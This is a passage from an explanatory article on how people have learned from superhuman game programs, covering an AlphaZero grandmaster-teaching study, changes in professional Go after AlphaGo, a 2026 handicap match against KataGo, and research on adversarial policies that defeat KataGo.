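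That difference matters four moves later. In AlphaZero's line, Black castles, White captures on d4 with a knight, Black recaptures with a pawn, and White's queen takes the pawn. Black then moves a knight to g4, opening a bishop's line of attack on the queen. White leaves the queen there and captures the knight with a pawn, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points for six on the usual scale.

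White has no immediate checkmate and continues developing pieces. Schut and colleagues say White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If that pawn were still on its original square, White would be lost.

Players have long known how to provoke a weakness, and they have sacrificed queens for even longer, but the grandmaster was surprised to see the two ideas combined. White has to see at move 9 that one small pawn move will decide whether a queen sacrifice at move 13 wins or loses. Black can avoid the sacrifice by not attacking the queen, but then White has safely won the pawn on d4.

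Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move to d2. In one continuation, White later sacrifices the pawn on b4, even though White's king on b1 would normally need its shelter. The grandmaster missed this too, then explained it well after seeing the solution, noting that the queen move stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn and makes the later b4 push more effective.

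Schut and colleagues admit that it's hard to say what these two puzzles have in common beyond a quiet move followed by an unusual sacrifice. Their graph of how the concept relates to familiar ones links it to space and to recapturing material, but this describes it only roughly. They suspect that people learn to associate each idea with certain kinds of position, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely.

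The preprint also discusses a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. AlphaZero's solutions to two of the puzzles for this concept were pawn advances to g4 on move 33 and to a4 on move 18, on opposite sides of the board and at different stages of the game. A player who sees only a handful of examples, without a description, has to guess which features matter and may well choose the wrong ones. The failure could therefore come from the teaching method as much as from the concept.

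### How strong the evidence is

The pooled improvement is 22 percentage points. Treating all puzzles as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 40 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, but the true effect could be small. Nearly half of the improvement came from the first grandmaster, whose initial score was zero. The other three together went from 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

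Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error looks too small. With eight rises, two falls, three ties and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it must be at least about 0.32. The gain would then still be significant by the usual standard, but much less decisively than reported. A cruder test that counts only the direction of each change gives a borderline result. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time.

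The grandmasters solved different puzzles before and after teaching, but Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the two phases at random, so neither set should be systematically easier. With four puzzles per concept, chance can still affect individual results a good deal, which is one reason for the wide interval.

The lack of a control group matters more. By the end of phase 2, a grandmaster had seen a dozen or more solutions, many of them slow, odd-looking moves. This alone could help in phase 3, because a player who distrusts the obvious move will sometimes find AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that top players routinely look for non-obvious ideas and are therefore harder to influence in this way than weaker players.

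That reply is only partly convincing. Top players do look for surprising moves, but in a real game they don't know whether the position contains one. In this study, they could learn that it usually did. The puzzles also included no decoys, such as a similar position in which provoking the pawn would be a mistake, so the study can't distinguish understanding a concept from a general preference for strange moves. The researchers trained some of the student networks on random AlphaZero positions, which was a suitable control. They could also have used such positions in half of the grandmasters' lessons, or included phase 3 puzzles from concepts the player had not studied.

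The marking is also a problem because it treated AlphaZero's move as the right answer, when that move is not always the only good one. A lesser problem is that the scores depend partly on the marker's judgement. According to the preprint, a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as a mistake, which prevents lucky guesses from inflating the scores but requires the marker to assess the reasoning.

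McGrath and colleagues give an example from the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Many experts consider knight to f6 and pawn to a6 equally good for Black's third move. Of four AlphaZero networks that differed only in the randomness of their training, two gave the knight move a prior of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave the pawn move almost as much. A puzzle based on that position would treat one of two good answers as wrong, and which one would depend on the training run. Schut and colleagues ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, which should exclude most cases of this kind. But those values came from AlphaZero itself, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that some of the puzzles were poor.

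The study also didn't measure whether the lessons lasted or improved the players' results. Gukesh became world champion in December 2024, but a few hours with AlphaZero's puzzles can't explain that, because a world-class player's preparation involves so much else. Schut and colleagues fairly call their experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. The four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after seeing examples, which makes it plausible that they learned specific concepts but doesn't demonstrate it.

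### Later attempts

As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The puzzles are public, so other researchers could give them to new players and add a control group. Finding new concepts in AlphaZero would be harder for outsiders because its code and games are proprietary.

Researchers outside DeepMind have therefore turned to other chess programs. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applied the comparison of good and bad lines to the open-source Leela Chess Zero. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents Leela's activations as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method separates features associated with the better line from those associated with the worse one, so it can find many candidate concepts at once, whereas Schut and colleagues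 solved a new optimisation problem for each concept.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, also examined whether deeper layers contain less human ideas, using a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. They call the deeper representations "alien", but the fall in accuracy doesn't establish this. Accuracy would also fall if the later layers mainly prepare the choice of move, as McGrath and colleagues had pointed out. The network also learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of from self-play, so it is only indirect evidence about AlphaZero. However, Lomasov and colleagues rightly point out that the grandmaster study used only standard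 chess. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, their network's play dropped close to amateur level, so knowledge that looks general in standard positions may not be.

A feature that a program uses consistently may mean little to a person. For *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), three players, from a near-beginner to a strong club player, rated how consistent and how complex features seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Such ratings help to find features that people can recognise, but recognising a feature is easier than learning to use it in a game.

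Others have tried to put an engine's ideas into words, which Schut and colleagues avoided. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) found that written descriptions could convey strategic information to people and to language models. They also found that descriptions made up only of concepts had limitations, and that it was important to test a strategy against replies outside the engine's main line. This fits the bishop example, where "provoke a weakness" would be little help to a player who didn't know what to do after the pawn moved.

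Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, built a test that includes decoys, which the grandmaster study lacked. Language models had to find a motif that appeared in positions after an engine's best move but not after a weaker one. Press and Golubev then tested the motif on new positions, including some where the best move was played but a later mistake lost the advantage. They scored each motif by its accuracy on the group of positions where it did worst.

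Most explanations failed this test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1 per cent when it was only asked for motifs, and its explanations often failed because it picked incidental details such as the squares of the two queens. Its score rose to 29.6 per cent when it could first build a collection of motifs by testing them on 200,000 positions. The same procedure raised its score in Go from 15.9 to 31.4 per cent.

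Many of the motifs were familiar, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops. A stranger motif, from another model, counted only the material on the 16 central squares. Fifteen titled players preferred explanations from the new method in 60 per cent of comparisons, but the interval of 49 to 71 per cent includes an even split, so the preference may not be real. When two of them judged the same pair, they agreed only 63 per cent of the time. Press and Golubev also tested whether motifs describe good positions, which is separate from whether the engine relies on them.

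An alternative is to let people question the program. Schut and colleagues suggested that players could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which the model gives examples of a superhuman chess concept and sets quizzes to find gaps in the person's understanding. The final test would be whether the person can predict how strongly a new position shows the concept. This would avoid the problem that a position can have several good moves. If that test is impossible, one could measure whether the player's Elo rating improves, to see whether the knowledge is useful.

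Pilot experiments for *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) show how hard it is to measure such teaching, even in a task much simpler than chess. The researchers wanted people to learn a strategy that accepts early losses for a larger gain later. Most participants in one pilot learned it, but some people who did the same task after learning alone or seeing only short-sighted solutions also used it. After the researchers made the strategy harder to discover, three of ten participants understood it but struggled to carry it out. A chess player could easily have the same problem, knowing that a quiet move might prepare a queen sacrifice but unable to calculate whether a particular sacrifice works.

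## What professional Go players learned from the programs

Professional Go players have had strong programs on their own computers for years, whereas the grandmasters in DeepMind's study had a few hours with AlphaZero's solutions. The professionals' tournament games show how their play has changed. There is no control group, because nearly all professionals gained access to the programs at about the same time. But game records go back decades or even centuries, so researchers can check whether play after AlphaGo differs from earlier play.

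DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so at first players could only study its games. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) dates the change to February 2017, when Leela gave professionals their first chance to use a strong program themselves. Two years later Beomgeun Cho, an official of the Korea Baduk Association, told Facebook AI (2019) that almost every competitive professional in Korea was using the company's ELF program to analyse games. Cho also credited ELF with raising the level of play worldwide, though the praise comes from Facebook's own announcement.

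### Better moves after 2016

The best-known study of the change is *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). It analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game because players seemed to have learned most there. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), by two of the same researchers, had already documented an improvement. It compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals with a program's choices, using games from January 2014 to March 2020.

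Shin and colleagues used KataGo to rate the moves. For every position, KataGo chose its own move after simulating 10,000 continuations. It then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's move. The quality of the player's move is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If the estimates are 52 per cent after KataGo's move and 50 per cent after the player's, the player's move scores 98.

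Average move quality barely changed from 1950 to 2016 and then rose steeply. The analysis allows for differences between players, so a few talented newcomers can't explain the rise. The first ten moves did seem to improve slightly in the 1980s before getting worse again. The researchers speculate that players found better openings but dropped them because they couldn't tell how good the openings were.

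Shin and colleagues measure a game's novelty by the first move at which it departs from every earlier game in the collection. They subtract that move's number from 60, so a game that becomes new at move 10 scores 50 and one that becomes new at move 20 scores 40. The growing collection pushes scores down over time, because a game has to go further before it becomes unique, but scores jumped after 2016.

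The researchers then tested whether the new moves had improved more than the others. Each game has one "new move", the move that first made the game unique. The table shows their estimates of average move quality, in percentage points relative to an ordinary move before 2016.

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

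New moves improved almost twice as much as the others, but even after 2016 they were on average slightly worse than other moves. They also make up only about one in 60 moves in the study, so they account for roughly 3 per cent of the total improvement. This evidence doesn't fully support the title's suggestion that players improved by becoming more novel. Novel openings may have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players then handled better, but the regression doesn't test that. Shin and colleagues leave the question of whether novelty caused the improvement to future research.

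The timing is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement, because it is hard to think of another event that would have ended a 66-year plateau so abruptly. A comparison with players who lacked the programs would strengthen the case. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, cite a study by Shin and others whose comparison group was Go players who were serving in the Korean army when the new programs came out.

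### Understanding or memory

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had improved simply by memorising the programs' moves. In one test, they removed the professionals' moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of the total. The quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016, which copying KataGo's first choices can't explain.

By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, so players could no longer follow a memorised game. The quality of moves 21 to 50 still rose. So did the quality of replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's preferred moves, where a player who had learned only the main line would have to think for themselves.

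To test whether the rise in novelty came from professionals repeating the programs' games, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection, dated as if played just before AlphaGo's victory. If it had, many of the professionals' "new" moves would no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings. They are much less effective at detecting memorised joseki, because a joseki takes up one corner and a player can repeat it when the rest of the board is completely different. Players often don't get to the last corners until after move 20, so part of the improvement at moves 21 to 50 could still come from memory. Better replies could also come from memory, since anyone who studies a joseki seriously also learns how to answer the common deviations.

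The test that excludes KataGo's first choices has a similar gap, because professionals studied with several programs, which can prefer different moves when two are nearly equal. A player may have memorised KataGo's second choice from ELF or Leela Zero. Understanding and memory are also hard to separate in principle, because strong players remember sequences partly by understanding them. The grandmaster study came closer to a direct test by giving players new positions that called for a particular idea.

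### How much better

In September 2025, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale argued in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the same data show little effect. The critique examines the formula for move quality, and the size of the improvement depends on what that formula measures.

An average gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up over the opening, since each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If a typical professional from after 2016 played one from before, the gains would total about 18 percentage points. KataGo's estimate for an even game would then shift to roughly 68 to 32, which is a real advantage between two players of KataGo's strength.

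This advantage is worth much less between people. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, a study of professional and computer games by Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), notes that programs turn opening leads of only 1.5 to 2 points into a decisive advantage, so an estimate of 68 per cent probably corresponds to a lead of about a point. In the same study, half of recent professional games ended with one player at least 12.4 points ahead. Later mistakes would often erase a one-point lead held after 60 moves.

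Those mistakes mostly come later in the game. Cerioli and colleagues counted moves that cost at least three points while the result was still open. Recent professionals made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves. The rate rose to between 5 and 10 per cent at moves 80 to 150, and to nearly 15 per cent at moves 170 to 190, when players may be tired and short of time. Shin and colleagues therefore measured improvement in the part of the game where professionals now make the fewest large errors. Their study can't show whether players also improved after move 60.

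Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) analysed 749,190 moves in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* and also found that quality improved most in the early stages, as players came to agree more with the program's suggestions. The improvement therefore seems well supported, but it is easy to exaggerate. The essayist Karlsson wrote that within a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest players before AI. He later corrected this because he had misread a graph, mistaking a band that showed the uncertainty of the average for the range of players.

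The critic's reading is reasonable if "effect" means the chance of winning a game between people, but less reasonable as a claim about learning. The average professional's opening play improved within a few years, after players had made no comparable progress since 1950.

### New joseki, but fewer of them

The change is easier to see in the corners. For *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues collected nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fought. Players quickly abandoned the sequences that had been most popular before 2017. The new most popular sequence had almost never been played before then, and its share reached 18.7 per cent.

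The new sequences were also more balanced, according to KataGo-style win estimates. A joseki should leave both players about equally well off, and the estimated chance of winning changed less from move to move in the new joseki than in the old ones.

Players also began to choose from a much smaller set of sequences. The four most common had together made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total each year, and their share rose to as much as 37 per cent. Choi and colleagues also squared each sequence's share and added up the squares to get the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular sequences to 20.

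This is compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found. If most professionals switch to the same few new joseki, their games depart from historical ones but look more like each other. The two studies also measure different things, since one covers the whole board and the other a single corner.

The strongest players converged the most on the same sequences. In 2021, the ten most common sequences made up 66.8 per cent of those started by the top tenth of players and 52.6 per cent of those started by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to how well players understand the programs' recommendations. The programs don't explain them, so a player needs great skill to work out why a sequence is good and how to continue after it.

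That may be true, but there are other explanations. Top players may spend more time with the programs, have better hardware, or face opponents who punish an inferior joseki more reliably. Memorising the program's favourite lines would also produce this convergence. The researchers found that players now spend less thinking time on the standard sequences and more on the later stages, where they can't prepare, but this fits either view.

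Go players also followed authorities before superhuman programs existed. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an increasingly popular eighth move that Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, criticised in 1996. Professionals soon stopped playing it, even though it had a respectable record.

Beheim's study covers 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024 and mainly tracks the first two moves. Beheim measured how fast openings were changing by comparing each opening's share of games in one period with its share in the period before. The rate of change spiked in 2018 and then returned to its level from before AlphaGo. Moves 3 to 5 followed the same pattern.

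A return to the old level means only that players stopped changing their openings so quickly, not that they went back to the old ones. Still, the spike was small by historical standards. In the 1930s young Japanese professionals tried radically new openings, most of which disappeared after the Second World War. Beheim found no comparable upheaval after AlphaGo. A map of games based on their first 50 moves also shows no new clusters.

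However, the first two moves are a coarse measure, because they show which corner points the players choose but not what happens there afterwards. A professional can start on the same 4-4 points as in 2010 and then play the early 3-3 invasion. Players kept the broad plan of the opening but replaced much of the detail, which probably explains why Beheim describes incremental change while Choi and colleagues describe old joseki becoming obsolete.

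Beheim's results also show that much of the loss of variety in whole-board openings came before AI. The diversity of the first two moves was lowest in 1996 and 2012, before strong programs existed, and rose moderately when they arrived. By then the internet had joined many small communities of players into a few large ones, where a consensus can spread quickly. The sharp change in corner sequences after 2017 is much easier to attribute to the programs.

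### More of the board left unsettled

Cerioli and colleagues looked for a change in style beyond particular openings. They measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on each other, which they call strategic tension. Tension is low when players can treat each fight separately and high when a move in one area may decide what happens in several others.

To calculate it, they first had KataGo predict who would own each point at the end. They divided the board into groups of stones and contested zones, the empty areas where the prediction was uncertain. They then placed an extra stone at random and recorded how much the predicted ownership around each group or zone shifted, and repeated this five times. Two areas have a strong link if their predictions consistently shift together, whether towards the same player or towards opposite ones. The full formula for the link between areas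 i and j is

w = e^(−d/L) × |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| × √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19

where d is the distance between the areas, L is a length that shrinks as the board fills up, and Δ is the shift in predicted ownership. The factors E give more weight to large contested zones and, in links between two groups, to groups with few liberties.

The tension of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these links. In a simplified example, three areas all linked to each other with strength 1 have a tension of 2. Adding a separate trio elsewhere on the board leaves the tension at 2, because the two trios aren't linked. If all six areas were linked to each other, the tension would be 5.

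Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. Games played after 2016 had higher tension than those from 2000 to 2015, and only slightly less than Leela Zero's games. They conclude that players have learned from AI to leave more of the board unresolved.

The timing is a problem for that conclusion. Tension was fairly stable until 2007 and began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise to programs such as Crazy Stone, which introduced Monte Carlo tree search around 2006. But no program beat a professional in a game without handicap stones until AlphaGo did in 2015, so it's hard to see why professionals would have changed their style to follow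 these much weaker programs.

Something else must have started or contributed to the rise, and it may have continued after 2016. One possibility is stronger competition between countries. Another is a change in the sample, which combines Japanese title matches with international tournaments. A shift in the proportion of each could raise the average even if no player changed style.

The study's main statistical test doesn't separate these causes. It fits a straight line to the whole period and finds a significant upward trend, which would also appear if AlphaGo had made no difference. A more useful test would compare tension after 2016 with the level that the existing rise would have produced. That is difficult with only two four-year periods between 2008 and 2015.

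Higher tension also doesn't mean better play. Random play produces more tension than professional play, and beginners produce even more because they crowd stones together in local fights. Among human players, tension falls as skill increases. Cerioli and colleagues use this to argue that modern professionals aren't just playing better in the traditional sense, and they may be right. But compared with earlier professionals, modern ones play slightly closer to the previous move, touch enemy stones more often and capture more. Some of the added tension could therefore come from more close fighting rather than from coordinating the whole board as programs do.

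The programs' joseki could be part of the explanation after 2016. For instance, the shortened 3-3 invasion leaves the corner less settled. If many professionals adopt a few such sequences, average tension may rise even without a change in how they think about the rest of the board.

In positions where the result was still open, professionals made errors of three points or more on 4.4 per cent of moves, compared with 2.1 per cent for programs in computer tournaments. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people have learned to enter more complicated positions but still find them harder to handle than programs do.

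### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He received two handicap stones, so he had two black stones on the board before KataGo made its first move. The match gives a rough measure of how far the best human player still is from a strong program.

Shin Jin-seo had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while he was thinking. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), gives these conditions and estimates the handicap at about 17 points.

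He lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He had hoped to win all three games, but after this defeat he thought winning even one would be hard.

For the second game, two days later, he chose a long joseki named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. A long joseki settles much of the board early, which leaves the program less room to catch up. It presumably also let him rely on his preparation for longer. The plan worked in the opening, but KataGo attacked in the middle of the game, and for a while he thought he was losing. He found the right response and won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that this made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, even with a handicap.

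KataGo changed its opening for the deciding game on 21 July, placing its first stone on a 3-4 point. Shin Jin-seo responded calmly and again kept to his plan of avoiding fights and securing territory. From move 80 he attacked along the top and built a large area reaching into the centre. There was no major battle, and he won by 11.5 points, according to a Yonhap report relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that the game lasted 221 moves.

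Avoiding fights makes sense for a player who starts 17 points ahead, because every complication gives the stronger side a chance to gain. 羊城晚报 adds a psychological reason, which is that when a program starts a fight or ignores a threatened group, a human opponent tends to assume it has already worked out the answer.

Shin Jin-seo's two consecutive wins against KataGo at a two-stone handicap surprised people in Korean Go. Yonhap reported that most had expected him to lose and would have considered one win a success. According to the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, KataGo had dominated its earlier two-stone games against professionals. The wins were therefore an achievement, but they don't show that people have caught up with the program.

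Yonhap puts his starting lead from the handicap in the third game at 18.5 points, slightly above the other estimate. By these estimates, KataGo gained about 12 to 14 points on him in the second game and 5 to 7 in the third. If he had lost ground at the same rate in an even game, he would have lost both. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a player who is ahead will give up a few points for safety, and he would have had to play quite differently without the extra stones.

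Three games are also too few to determine the right handicap. Two wins out of three are consistent with a true winning chance anywhere from about 10 to 99 per cent, so the gap between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo under these conditions could be close to two stones or clearly smaller.

The time limits add to the uncertainty. In the second game KataGo made about 145 moves at no more than 20 seconds each, so it could calculate for at most about 50 minutes, while Shin Jin-seo had most of the remaining four hours. With more time per move, or permission to think during his turns, the program would probably have played better, by an amount that depended on its hardware and on which network the organisers used. Programs gain less and less from each doubling of search, so KataGo may already have been near its best at 20 seconds.

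KataGo estimates its chances of winning as if its opponent were about as strong as itself. Against such an opponent, the handicap left it with only about a 1 per cent chance at the start of the third game. A program that modelled human mistakes might have chosen positions where Shin Jin-seo was more likely to make one, even if doing so lost a few points. KataGo did train on some games with a similar handicap, but only against itself.

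The match also does not show how much of Shin Jin-seo's strength came from studying with programs, since nobody can test how he would have played without them. By all accounts, he won with sound, careful moves, but he needed two extra stones. Much weaker players, by contrast, have beaten strong Go programs without a handicap by using the cyclic attack.

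## How weak opponents were trained to beat KataGo

In 2022 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat KataGo without a handicap, using a method learned from a small program that beginners can beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) explain how they trained this program in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They call it an adversarial policy because its only purpose was to beat one fixed opponent, which they call the victim.

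### Judging a player by its worst opponent

A program's Elo rating reflects its results against the opponents it has played. Exploitability measures how badly it does against the opponent best suited to beat it. If v* is the result of perfect play by both sides and v(π, b) is the result that player π gets against that opponent, b, then the exploitability of π is v* − v(π, b), which is zero for a perfect player.

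Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go, because finding the most damaging opponent would mean searching the whole game. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead trained a program to approximate that opponent. Fixing one player's behaviour turns the game into a single-player problem, so they could use ordinary reinforcement learning to look for a way to win. The result is a lower limit on exploitability, since a better attacker might do more damage.

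A strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Every practical Go program surely has a losing line, so how hard that line is to find matters more than whether it exists.

Timbers and colleagues tested their method on DeepMind's own copies of AlphaZero. In chess, the attacker beat an early version of the network but failed against later ones, probably because it lost every game against them and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, it succeeded however much the victim searched, though more search made the exploit slower to find. The attacker got the victim to make a losing pass in a position that the victim's value network rated as a certain win. In one case, the search lowered its estimate for the pass to 0.23, where 0 is a loss and 1 is a win, but the program still played it because the pass had already received so many visits.

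In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) changed the board instead of training an opponent. They added one or two stones to positions from real games and used an 800-visit search to check that the stones made no difference. In one example, KataGo with 50 visits correctly captured a large white group. With two irrelevant stones added, it saved four of its own stones instead and let the white group live. The correct move's prior had become so small that 50 visits weren't enough to find it. Adding two stones produced a losing move in 58 per cent of the AlphaGo Zero games the researchers tried.

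Wang and colleagues object that no opponent could add these stones in a game, because one of them belongs to KataGo. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could make it resign. Wang and colleagues' adversaries can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

### How the attacker learns

Wang and colleagues let the attacker run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs, but not see its weights. This was less access than the public has, since anyone can download KataGo with its weights. KataGo's network stayed fixed during each stage of training.

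The adversary learns in almost the same way as KataGo, with three differences. It plays its training games against the victim instead of against itself. It learns only from positions where it is to move, so that it doesn't also learn to imitate the victim. Its tree search predicts the victim's replies with the victim's own policy network, whereas normal self-play uses one network for both sides.

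In most of the experiments, this search models the victim as playing directly from its policy network, without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues also tried running the victim's full search at each of its turns in the tree, which is more accurate but far too slow for regular use. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move could take about 2.5 million network evaluations.

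The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and takes about a fiftieth as much compute to run. It starts with random weights, so at first it would lose every game against a strong opponent. So Wang and colleagues began with an old, weak KataGo network and moved on to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. KataGo's extra training targets, such as predicting who will own each point, also let the adversary learn something from games it lost.

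### Tricking KataGo into passing

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The adversary was trained for 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, which is 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary takes one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board and scatters a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

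The outcome depends on how the board is scored. KataGo played under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard set for computer Go, in which an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The computer automatically removes hopeless stones only if the area around them would be safe even if its owner passed on every turn. KataGo's area wasn't that secure, so the adversary's stray stones stayed on the board and KataGo lost nearly all its territory, while the adversary kept its corner.

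KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 test games. After its last move, its network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but one more pass would make it lose by about 86.

If the game were scored the way people score theirs, the players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily. Lan and colleagues make this objection, and Timbers and colleagues had acknowledged the same problem with their own exploit. The attackers concede on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that KataGo's high estimate is right in a way.

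Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and was set to use. The network receives the rules as an input, and it had trained on this version of the rules more often than any other. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass more like a person. A commenter in the forum thread *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* points out that the choice between the plain and modified Tromp-Taylor rules affects only the decision about when to pass.

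The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake. But the mistake was in judging when to stop playing, which is little evidence about KataGo's skill at fighting or surrounding territory. The mistake also disappears with a little search. The adversary won only 15 per cent of games when KataGo had 8 visits per move, and Wang and colleagues found that the adversary could not exploit KataGo at all at 32 or more visits.

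Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code to forbid it from passing while it has any legal move outside completely safe territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the fixed program. The change can force KataGo to make a bad move, because in some positions whoever moves first loses stones and passing is correct. Still, the fixed KataGo was about as strong as the original, so they trained a new adversary against it.

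### The cyclic attack

The new adversary found a different weakness, which has nothing to do with passing or scoring. Its method has four steps.

1. The adversary builds a small group inside an area that KataGo controls, with barely enough room to live.
2. KataGo surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside, cutting it off from KataGo's other groups.
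4. It fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it.

The ring is often so large that its capture decides the game. KataGo usually has plenty of time to save the ring by connecting it to another group or capturing some of the stones around it, but plays elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues describe one game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10. On move 20 the adversary started a small group in the upper left that a human player would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it stayed near the edges and let KataGo take the centre. From move 74 it spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring of KataGo's stones around its small group. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. After that the ring was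 lost, though play went on for another 109 moves.

Partway through training, before it learned the ring attack, the adversary relied on large groups of other shapes that were short of liberties, with many small captures going on around them. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Towards the end of training, the adversary increasingly set up the ring attack so that KataGo's decisive mistake came several moves before the capture, where search is less likely to detect it.

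### More search helps, but not enough

The table gives the adversary's results with 600 visits per move. The 95 per cent intervals show the uncertainty in each figure due to chance.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing fix | Games | Adversary's wins | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% | 94.3–96.9% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
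| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The adversary also won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the fix did not cause the weakness. Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network outplays the best humans at somewhat more than 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer, and ELF OpenGo beat top professionals with only 80,000.

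More search helps KataGo avoid some of these losing moves, but not all. In ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. Wang and colleagues also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. It chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion visits.

Averaging can't cancel the value network's error if the network rates the ring as safe in nearly every position the search reaches. More visits mostly add more wrong estimates until the search gets close to the capture.

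The adversary took 2,223 V100-days to train, about 14 per cent of KataGo's estimated total. That total is a lower bound, so the true share is probably smaller. A version trained for about half as long won 94 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary trained on only about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, but each game late in training took a lot of compute because KataGo searched for so long.

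### Beating KataGo and losing to beginners

Strength at Go is not a single quantity. The adversary's score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points over a superhuman program, but an author who was a Go novice beat the adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. Wang and colleagues also let the public play it on the KGS server for a month. After more than 2,300 games it was ranked around 17 kyu, which is beginner level.

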